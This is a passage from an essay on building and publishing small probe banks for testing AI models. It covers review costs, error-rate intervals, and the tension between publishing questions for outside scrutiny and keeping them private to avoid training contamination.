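Much of the appeal of a small bank is that it takes little work, and these practices add more. Model M could answer all the questions in minutes, but the invented team spends about 12 hours on review and two on working out the answers a second time, and the human comparison takes six hours of other people's time.

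One confirmed error would refute the claim that Model M always solves such problems, so people who think a single clear failure is enough may find the rest of this work excessive. The team needs it only to say how common the errors are, what causes them and whether the search program helps. People who think lists of failures understate what models can do will object that the team never tried telling the model to check its multiplication. That is a reasonable next experiment, and the written claim already limits the results to default settings.

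The team could also have spent less time on review and more on writing tasks. With 72 tasks and the same share of failures, the interval would narrow to between 24% and 45%. But the extra mismatches would need checking too, and a more precise estimate isn't much use if a quarter of the mismatches aren't errors.

Publishing a probe bank causes a harder problem, because developers may train later models on its questions. Wang warns against training models on MIRROR's records and then testing them on the same questions, but can't enforce this. The Network's guide suggests keeping questions or answers private. In July 2026, NIST started a programme that does so, using data that *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes as exclusive. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme will begin with models that interpret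 images as well as text, so it won't immediately help with banks like this one.

The team could publish these 18 tasks and hold back another 18 for later models. The second set would need different stories and a different way of asking, because Llama's training on the problem about Alice's family showed that new numbers in the old stories wouldn't be enough. Even then, anyone who tests a model over the internet sends the questions to the company that runs it.

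Keeping everything private would be worse for a small bank, because outsiders couldn't look for mistakes in it. Lawsen could spot the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles because Apple's team had published the rules and the size of the boat.
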